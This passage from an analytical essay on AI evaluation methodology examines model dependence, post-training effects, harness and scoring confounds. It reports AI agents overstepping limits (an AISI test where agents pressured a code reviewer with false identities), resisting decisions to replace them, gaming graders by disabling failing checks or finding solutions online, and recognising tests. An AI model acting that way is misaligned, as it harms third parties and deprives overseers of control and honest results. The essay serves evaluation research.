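Goel and colleagues then used nine models to judge 39 others, without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Many agent tests use a judge model, so dependence can affect the scoring as well as the behaviour. If the agent and its judge tend to miss the same error, the judge may pass a run that a human grader would fail.

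Those leaderboards consist mostly of models that developers have since replaced. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Models tend to favour some answer letters whatever the question, so Ding calculated the rates expected by chance from each model's own letter preferences and got 31%, 38% and 27%, respectively. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. With so few questions, the result can only support the larger studies. Ding calls it exploratory and lists shared pretraining biases, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes of the matching errors.

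### The reply that the questions are at fault

If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer, and the researchers will record a shared mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. Six of those questions had a faulty key or more than one correct answer.

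Faulty questions could also explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Suppose 4% of a test's questions have a wrong answer key, and two models answer all of these correctly, so both are marked wrong. On the questions both really miss, they pick the same wrong option 40% of the time. If both are marked wrong on 40% of the test, a tenth of those cases come from bad keys, and their measured agreement is 46%. If they are better models and both are marked wrong on only 8%, half the cases come from bad keys, and measured agreement rises to 70% even though their real mistakes are no more similar.

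Faulty keys probably don't explain all of the agreement, though. In Bradley's data, all 666 pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, typically by 13 standard deviations, and Bradley regards faulty questions as the exception. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the chance level, to 100%. Some of the remaining agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which would mislead people too.

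As with a faulty question, the task in an agent test can itself cause models to fail together. In many of the harmful ROGUE-AI sessions, no tool output had shown the hazard before the damage, so the agents that failed may have had only the task in common. Agents can also behave well for the same reason without sharing training data. If every agent refuses to delete a table labelled "customers", the likely reason is that refusing is sensible, and a common web page isn't needed to explain it. This kind of agreement is evidence that the behaviour is general, because an agent trained on other text would probably do the same.

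Errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence about agents. Picking the wrong answer to a chemistry question differs from running a destructive command ten steps into a task, and post-training for tool use may change the second behavior without affecting the first. The ROGUE-AI results are more direct evidence, since all five models caused harm in the same replications more often than independent failures would explain. But that pattern combines the effects of hazards that would make any agent fail with those of habits the models may have learned from the same text.

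### How many models sixteen models are worth

Statisticians can express dependence as an effective number of models, meaning how many independent models would give as much information as the related ones actually tested. Suppose n models have results with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

while the average of m independent models has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

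m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the term 1 + (n − 1)r to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect. A pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers, and the design effect measures how much less.

The 16 models in Anthropic's blackmail study count as 4 independent models if r is 0.2 and as about 1.9 if r is 0.5. Adding more models soon helps very little, because m can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, a hundred models count as 4.8 independent ones, and a thousand still count as fewer than 5.

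When models are even moderately dependent, their unanimous agreement is still evidence for generality, but much weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, agreement among five independent models favoured generality by about 400 to 1. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, the odds fall to about 36 to 1 at r = 0.2 and about 9 to 1 at r = 0.5.

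Nobody knows r for the behaviours that matter, such as whether two agents will both delete a production table. Studies of shared mistakes don't measure it. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time against 33% by chance, which is 40% of the largest possible excess. Using 0.4 as r would reduce sixteen models to the equivalent of 2.3 independent ones, but that figure describes only which wrong options models choose on exam questions, and it includes whatever agreement faulty questions produced.

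The correlation may well differ between behaviours, even within the same group of models. The five models in the ROGUE-AI study had fairly similar harm rates overall but very different rates on injected instructions. Companies train specifically against injected instructions, and their success may vary widely. A single value of r for "current models" would hide this variation. The formula also assumes that every pair of models is equally related, but the company and architecture effects in Kim and colleagues' data contradict this.

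Knowing a model's family isn't a safe substitute for measuring r either. In Bradley's comparison, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct made mistakes quite unlike those of all the other models, but neither its base model nor the 3.1 version stood out in this way.

To support a claim about all capable agents, researchers would have to estimate how much of a behaviour comes from common web text. That would require comparing groups of models trained on different text, much as Jäger compares languages across regions. If every model in the test was trained on roughly the same web text, there is only one group, and no calculation on its results can show how a second group would behave. Statistical corrections for ancestry can account for relationships within the group, but they can't replace a comparison with another group.

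Testing only a few models makes even more modest claims, such as a ranking of the models tested, less reliable. Didenko and colleagues warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Most agent studies test fewer than 11 models.

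## The view that differences between models reflect each developer's post-training

Critics who doubt that the models are independent emphasise how much training text they share. If they are right, that shared text cannot by itself explain why two models behave differently in the same test. In the database example, agents A and D may both have been trained on the same forum advice, yet their deletion rates differ by 19 points. Supporters of the post-training view conclude that the difference must come from what each developer did after pretraining.

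This view is plausible because developers use post-training to target particular behaviours. Models should therefore differ most where some developers have trained harder than others against a specific problem. The ROGUE-AI results fit this, since the five models' harm rates varied more for planted instructions, which developers train against, than across all incidents.

If D's post-training recipe accounts for the 19-point difference, A's developer could copy the recipe, and a regulator could ask why it hadn't. But copying it might achieve very little if the difference comes from D's pretraining.

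### What the argument leaves out

Models from different developers also differ in their pretraining, so post-training isn't the only possible explanation for differences between them. Developers start from common sources but filter them differently, add their own synthetic documents, train at different scales and stop collecting text at different dates. For instance, pretraining data that ends in June 2025 contains nothing about the Replit agent that deleted a production database that July. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that the unshared part of the data doesn't have to be large to affect a model's behavior.

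Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give examples of how widely pretraining differed among models from 2023 and 2024. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of its Qwen models. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by their benchmark results. The best dataset in one competition for pretraining data came from a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its reference. Developers say much less about their current mixtures, but with these practices a model could already learn how an assistant replies before post-training began.

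A supporter could count instruction data as post-training at whatever stage of training it is used. This broadens the claim to "the difference comes from something the developer chose", which is very likely true once the harness and task are the same but no longer helps anyone decide which choice to copy.

The same text can affect models of different sizes differently. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' data, older models did no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unless their pretraining used at least around 10²² arithmetic operations. Above that level, scores rose fairly sharply. So A and D could both have been trained on the same warning about live databases, and only the larger model might have learned to apply it.

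### Stable differences between models

The post-training view also requires the differences to be stable. If A and D swapped places whenever someone reworded the task, there would be no consistent difference for post-training to explain.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from six companies seven psychological questionnaires with a total of 157 items, on subjects such as personality, moral judgement and attitudes to social dominance. Each model completed the set five times in Chinese and five times in English, with every item in a fresh request. If a model hadn't chosen a valid option after five attempts, the researchers recorded a non-answer. They analysed the non-answers alongside the scores.

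They then trained classifiers to recognise which model had produced a set of responses. The best classifier was right about 84% of the time on runs held back from training, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained on the English responses still identified the model behind up to 78% of the Chinese ones. The models clearly have habits that persist across repeated runs and translation.

Models from the same developer don't always share those habits, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed on conscientiousness, emotional stability and moral disengagement. Flash also left 17% of items unanswered, compared with 2% for Flash-Lite. Google may have post-trained the two models differently, or the same post-training may work differently on a smaller model. Either way, a result for one model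 doesn't reliably predict results for its developer's other models.

All nine models tended to give caring and self-controlled answers and to reject dominance and cruelty. Shao and colleagues think this fits the similar aims of instruction tuning and safety training across companies. If so, post-training also makes models alike, and researchers can't simply attribute agreement to pretraining and disagreement to post-training.

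The study measured models' self-reports, and nobody knows how well these predict what an agent does with a database. Several models' answers also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions about two months later, though updates to the models may explain some of the change. Shao and colleagues warn against treating a provider's home country as a cause of the differences.

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) looked for signatures in how models respond to wording by adding combinations of 100 common adjectives to the instructions for 285 MMLU questions. Malmqvist estimated each adjective's Shapley value, the average change in accuracy from adding that word to the combinations without it, and ranked the adjectives by the size of their effect on each of five models. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o-mini, had a correlation of 0.44. The correlations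 for most other pairs were close to zero, such as 0.12 for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

Malmqvist calls this a lineage effect and suggests that shared architecture and training methods produced it. Those methods would include pretraining, so even solid evidence of a lineage effect wouldn't favour post-training as the explanation, and the evidence here isn't very solid. The same words mattered in both models but had different effects. "Academic" was among the most helpful words for o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller rerun with the original wording, the effect of "active" changed direction in both models and was under one percentage point of accuracy in each.

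The rankings also failed to carry over to a second benchmark. When Malmqvist repeated the procedure with 50 school science questions, the correlation between a model's new ranking and its own MMLU ranking was 0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3 70B. If a model's own rankings barely correlate across benchmarks, a difference between its ranking and that of another developer's model is weak evidence of how the two were trained. The evidence from the questionnaires is much stronger, but it too shows only that models differ reliably, and a base model would presumably have recognisable habits as well.

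### Unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test

Real differences between models can be far more dramatic than a questionnaire score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, set agents from several developers a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

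In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

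| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing runs is better than comparing actions, since one agent can take several connected actions in pursuit of one plan. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

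The runs weren't independent. AISI says the actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. An early run may therefore have made later ones more likely to go wrong, and the 2% figure makes the difference look better established than it is.

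Other causes could have contributed to the gap. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. If Mythos 5 had a disproportionate share of those runs, the prompt would explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. A less capable model might also have followed the rules only because it wasn't able to carry out a plan that broke them, in which case its developer's safety training would get undeserved credit.

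The runs are good evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way under those conditions, but fairly weak evidence about Anthropic's post-training. In its explanation, AISI mentions the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, the open internet access and the lack of an explicit instruction against such behaviour. Anthropic has said it plans to assess the transcripts itself. They may show what the agent was trying to do, but tracing the behaviour to a training stage would require testing versions of the model that differ only in that stage.

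### Changing only the post-training

Outside researchers can do something similar by training copies of an open model in different ways. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) made three versions of Mistral-Large-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral, and tested each as an agent.

They used a form of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites replies according to a written list of principles, and the rewritten replies become training examples. The three recipes were as follows.

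- **Helpful only:** 1,000 examples of ordinary helpful replies, with no constitution.
- **Virtuous:** the same helpful examples, plus replies to 2,000 safety-related prompts written under a constitution based on Aristotle's ethics. It encourages honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of self-worth.
- **Subordinate:** the same helpful examples and the same 2,000 prompts, but with replies written under a constitution that tells the model to accept human authority and let people set its goals.

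The virtuous and subordinate versions therefore differ only in how their training replies handle the same prompts. In the main safety test, each version ran 240 times in each of ten workplace scenarios, including a contaminated product lot, a delayed recall and fabricated signatories. A judge model scored whether the agent authorised the harmful act. Del Pinal and colleagues also ran thirty scenarios in which the agent learns of a decision about its own role, such as a plan to replace it. They counted how often the agent acted against the decision, including by merely asking for reconsideration.

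The table also includes a chat test of harmful requests, and the two agent tests on versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B made with similar recipes.

| Test | Starting model | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises the harmful act | Mistral | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Authorises the harmful act | Qwen | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| Acts against a decision about itself | Mistral | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
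| Acts against a decision about itself | Qwen | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Complies with a harmful chat request | Mistral | 35.0% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

On Mistral, the virtuous version authorised harm about 20 points less often than the subordinate one, which is roughly the gap between agents A and D. Pretraining cannot explain this difference, because all three versions share it. The difference is statistically significant even when each scenario counts as only one observation (p = 0.003). The smaller difference between the subordinate and helpful-only versions is not significant (p = 0.30).

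The pooled figures average over scenarios with very different results. In the contaminated lot scenario, the virtuous version authorised harm in 41% of runs and the subordinate version in 89%. In the drug launch scenario, both did so in over 90%. In a scenario about consumer data terms, the virtuous version authorised harm more often than the subordinate one, at 44% against 38%, although that difference could be chance. An evaluator who had tested only the last two scenarios would have concluded that the recipe hardly mattered.

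Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here for the post-training view. It shows that a modest amount of post-training can change what an agent does, but not that post-training explains the differences between commercial models. They wrote two constitutions with opposing aims, while rival companies probably want much the same from their agents. Their starting model had already been through Mistral's own post-training, so they measured only the effect of additional post-training. They also trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

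The Qwen results show that a recipe's effect depends heavily on the starting model. Training for subordination raised harmful authorisations by 45 points over the helpful-only version on Qwen, and by 5 on Mistral. The two virtuous versions authorised harm in 8.5% and 63.3% of runs, a gap the constitution can't explain because both had the same one. Each model wrote its own training replies, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the starting model and how much from the recipe. The two starting models gave much more similar results when the decision concerned the agent itself, so the starting model's influence also varies with the behaviour.

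Ranking the recipes also becomes hard. The subordinate version was the most willing to authorise harm but the least likely to resist decisions about itself. On Mistral, its training reduced compliance with harmful chat requests from 35% to 21% without reducing harmful authorisations by the agent. A developer could therefore report real progress on a chat test even though its agent is no safer.

### When some models have practised for the test

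Developers differ in how closely their training resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such training "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on leaked test data. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions may do better on MMLU without having seen any MMLU questions.

They studied 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. To compare models fairly, they accounted for computing power with the equation

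accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to mention practices of this kind, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

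The newer models' advantage seems to come mostly from practice on similar questions, not from more knowledge or better mathematical reasoning. To check this, the researchers gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar practice. Afterwards the newer models' advantage, θ, was small and not statistically significant on either test.

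Models with more computing power still scored higher after the extra training, and in a more regular pattern than before, so heavy training does not seem to have simply flattened all differences. The researchers also checked the method by recreating the problem. Using only older models, they trained copies of the larger ones on the task data, which produced a gap much like the one between old and new models. That gap also disappeared when they gave the trained and untrained groups the same further training.

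On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored them by which answer they assigned the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models had a large advantage, which the extra training removed.

The correction also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 from Alibaba looked better than Llama 2 from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Afterward, all three families performed about as well as expected from their computing power. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

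These models are old and the benchmarks are no longer hard, but the finding is a counterexample to the argument for post-training, because these were base models and the large differences between them arose before any post-training. The researchers found much the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

### Whether the correction suits a test of behaviour

The correction works for MMLU because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's knowledge, and the model's familiarity with lettered options distorts that measurement. The database test is meant to measure what the agent does when it finds a doubtful table, and extra training could change that behavior. Any realistic practice example has to show an agent doing something with such a table, and all four models will tend to copy what it does, whether that is asking first or deleting the table. The four rates would converge,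 but mainly because the evaluators had trained the same habit into every model. Since 3,000 examples were enough to create large differences between Del Pinal and colleagues' versions, training on the scale used for MMLU could easily overwrite the behavior the developers had trained.

The corrected result would also measure something different from what a company choosing between A and D wants to know, which is how the models behave as sold, including any habits from practice. Suppose D's developer had trained it on many database clean-ups like the one in the test. D's low deletion rate would then really come from post-training, and customers with similar databases would benefit from it. But D might not show the same restraint when deleting files or cancelling orders. Evaluators need new scenarios to find that out, and extra training can't replace them.

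A narrower version of the correction might still help. Evaluators could train every model on the harness's command format, using only harmless tasks, and run the database test before and after. If A and D then delete at the same rate, unequal skill with the tools may explain the original gap, but if the gap remains, that explanation is less likely. Even harmless examples could shift behaviour, because they show an agent finishing job after job without stopping to ask. Evaluators would need a control for this, such as a second copy of each model trained on the same number of examples without tools.

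All of this requires training the models, which developers of closed models allow only in limited ways, if at all. Evaluators can instead put a few worked examples in the prompt of any model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this a much weaker form of preparation than training, so it may not fully make up for the models' unequal practice. The examples would still have to avoid showing the agent how to behave around live data.

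## The view that the test setup produces much of what is attributed to the model

In the database example, agent D may delete less because it runs inside a product that asks for confirmation before every destructive command. Some evaluators think such explanations are common enough that a score should be attributed to the model, the harness, the environment (the machines, files and network the agent works with) and the scoring rule together, rather than to the model alone. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) makes this argument for agentic tests in particular, because these tests measure a whole system and any part of it can be a confounder.

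The test setup can make models look alike as well as different, because a single fault in a shared setup can cause unrelated models to fail in the same way.

### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to six models, each from a different company, in four configurations, following a preregistered plan. The models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

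In the direct configuration, the model simply answered the question. The ReAct harness let it reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, and read the result. It could do this for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call that didn't show the original question, and combined the answers in a final call.

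The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and XSTest combined with OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has just expressed. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

Over all four benchmarks, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent harness stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Under map-reduce, scores fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA but rose by 8.4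 on XSTest and OR-Bench.

Part of the loss probably came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the harness usually dropped the options when it split a question into sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than five of the sub-questions at any one position. In a test on 200 questions, adding the options back to every sub-question recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Someone who saw only the scores would not know that the harness had removed part of the question, and might conclude that delegating work makes models less safe.

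The instructions inside a harness also affect accuracy. In another experiment, on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the harness asked the model to check for bias. The most forceful version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Many of the new errors were answers of "cannot be determined" to questions the passage answered.

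The pooled results hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of answers on the sycophancy benchmark in which the model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered those questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
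| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

On the same questions, Opus's lead over Llama 4 falls from 38 points with direct calls to 2.4 points with map-reduce. From the direct-call results, an evaluator might conclude that Anthropic trains against sycophancy much better than Meta does. The lead may have shrunk because Opus carried the user's politics or opinions into its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama 4 did, and answers were more sycophantic where that happened. But Gringras found this pattern only after seeing the results, and it may not be the cause.

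### Answer format and scoring rules

Gringras also asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table leaves out a control set of only ten questions, on which the two formats gave nearly the same score.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisted) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
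| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers by their letter, while a judge model scored the open-ended answers, so these differences of about 5 to 20 points combine the effects of format and scoring. They don't show that the models behave more safely in one format. The choice of version still affects comparisons between companies. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in the multiple-choice version (57% versus 42%) but less often in the open-ended version (60% versus 75%).

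Even the rule for extracting the answer letter from a reply can change a model's score. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and may mention several options before it answers. When Gringras's program took the last answer in the reply instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed. Under the first-answer rule, a reader could have mistaken a 16-point parsing error for a fault in Meta's training.

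### How a small share of variance can hide a large effect

In Gringras's analysis, the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of harness for only 0.5%. The harness's small share is mostly a result of how variance works for yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't show that the harness hardly matters.

Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% were safe, so the variance of a single answer is about 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The harness's share compares the variance of the four harness averages with that total:

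harness share = variance of the four averages / variance of all answers ≈ 0.00086 / 0.19 ≈ 0.45%

A harness that causes one extra unsafe answer in every 14 therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. Nearly 78% of the variance is within single combinations of model, harness and benchmark, where answers vary with question difficulty and chance. Most of the variance between benchmarks comes from the sycophancy set, where only about a third of answers count as safe, compared with 75% to 91% on the other three.

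Averaging also cancels effects that go in opposite directions, as with Opus and Llama 4. Those effects are part of the interaction between model and harness, which also explains only 0.5% of the variance. The three-way interaction of model, harness and benchmark explains a further 0.8%. Both shares look small for the same arithmetical reason, but DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

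Comparisons between developers should weigh the harness's share against the model's, which is only 1.5%. The interaction between harness and benchmark explains as much as the model does. Gringras also estimated how reliably models would keep their relative positions in overall score if the harnesses and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the ranking is reliable.

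Gringras ran sets of questions, rather than agentic tasks, through agent harnesses. The model had no files to delete, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable records contained a tool call. The results show that a harness can change a safety score a great deal, but they do not show how much it would change a deletion rate.

### Tests in which the model acts

Coding tests provide more direct evidence about agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of two harnesses and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. The team wrote one harness, a minimal one, and the other, R2E-Gym, has more features. The temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it should always choose the most probable one.

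At temperature 0, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.8% of the problems in the minimal harness and 35.4% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% and 19.2%, so switching to R2E-Gym cut Devstral-2's lead from 43 points to 16.

DeepSWE-preview's developers built it by giving Alibaba's Qwen3-32B extra post-training for coding in the R2E-Gym harness. In that harness at temperature 0, it solved slightly fewer problems than Qwen3-32B, which solved 22.3%. When each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%. An evaluator who set both temperatures to 0 for fairness would conclude that the extra training had slightly hurt performance.

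Bjarnason and colleagues also found that, across ten repeats of the same configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove this variation, because the software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences. Two runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different approaches to the problem. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each agent may therefore be entirely due to chance.

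The 19-point gap between A and D is too large for randomness to explain, but randomness still matters for safety because repeated runs make an action more likely to happen at least once. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A destructive action only has to happen once to do damage. If D deletes production data in 12% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in five clean-ups.

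The hardware can also change a score. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. With no limit on resources, the model scored 6 points higher than when the system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended amount. Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't measurably improve the score. Beyond that, the agent began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

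Limits like these can favour one model over another. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing several large data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The same memory limit can therefore produce a difference between developers, though Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

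Evaluators could check for such effects more easily if they compared models in the same harness more often. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

They also found several ways a comparison can go wrong unnoticed. OpenAI removed one setting from the interface for two of its models, which broke several harnesses for those models. Some hosting companies replace a model's weights without changing its name. One benchmark tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it withheld answers it had already found, so its low score on those tasks came from the combination of the instruction and the model.

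### Leaked solutions and exploited graders

An agent can also score well without doing the task. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own records for such cases. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each success. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found the solution online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. On the same benchmark, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 problems with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the fault, such as disabling a failing check.

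On CVE-Bench, an agent has to break into a server through a particular known weakness, but the grader checks only whether the expected damage occurred. GPT-4o sent one server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, so it would rarely change a whole ranking. However, the search may have missed cases, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Cheating matters more when a test has few tasks. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15, and several of them had loopholes.

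The harness can also leak answers. Kapoor and colleagues discovered, after paying for the runs, that one customer-service harness had exposed test data to the agents, and they dropped its results. They noticed the leak only because they had a language model read the logs, since the scores alone would have made the agent look good.

### Models that recognise a test

Models given the same harness, files and instructions may still not face the same test, because some may realise that the situation isn't real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, and also counted how often each model mentioned, in its output or its visible reasoning, that it might be in a test.

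Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, so the model may still have suspected something.

A difference in suspicion can look like a difference in safety. Suppose that any agent deletes production data in 34% of runs when it takes the database to be real, and in 4% when it suspects a test. The measured rate is then

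rate = 34% × (1 − s) + 4% × s

where s is the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test. If A suspects one in 10% of runs and D in 73%, their rates are 31% and 12%, as in the original example. D would be no safer than A on a customer's database that it believed to be real.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. A model may mention a possible test without acting on the thought, and Souly and colleagues saw models do this and carry on as though the situation were real. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion does no harm to the comparison if an unusual request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because its behaviour in the test is then still a fair guide.

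The team tried to reduce the remaining suspicion by making the environment more realistic. They copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and ran ordinary tasks from their own work in this simulated version. When asked to pick the simulated record from a pair in which the other was real, the best model was right only 62% of the time. However, the models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were much higher than in everyday work, which a better imitation of the software can't fix.

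### One fault in several developers' results

Faults in the setup can also produce agreement. Suppose the developers of A, B and C hire the same contractor to run the database test, and the contractor's template mislabels the live database as a practice copy. All three agents delete it. Each company publishes its own result, and readers see three rival companies confirm the same behavior, although one wrong label caused all three results. In the sum for the deletion rate, this fault is part of the site term and raises all three rates.

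This can happen without a contractor, whenever evaluators test several models with the same code. In Gringras's side experiment with three commercial agent frameworks, the code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so the four models could not choose "unknown", which is often the unbiased answer. As a result, it looked as though the frameworks made every model more biased. Gringras discovered the error by reading the exact text that the models had received.

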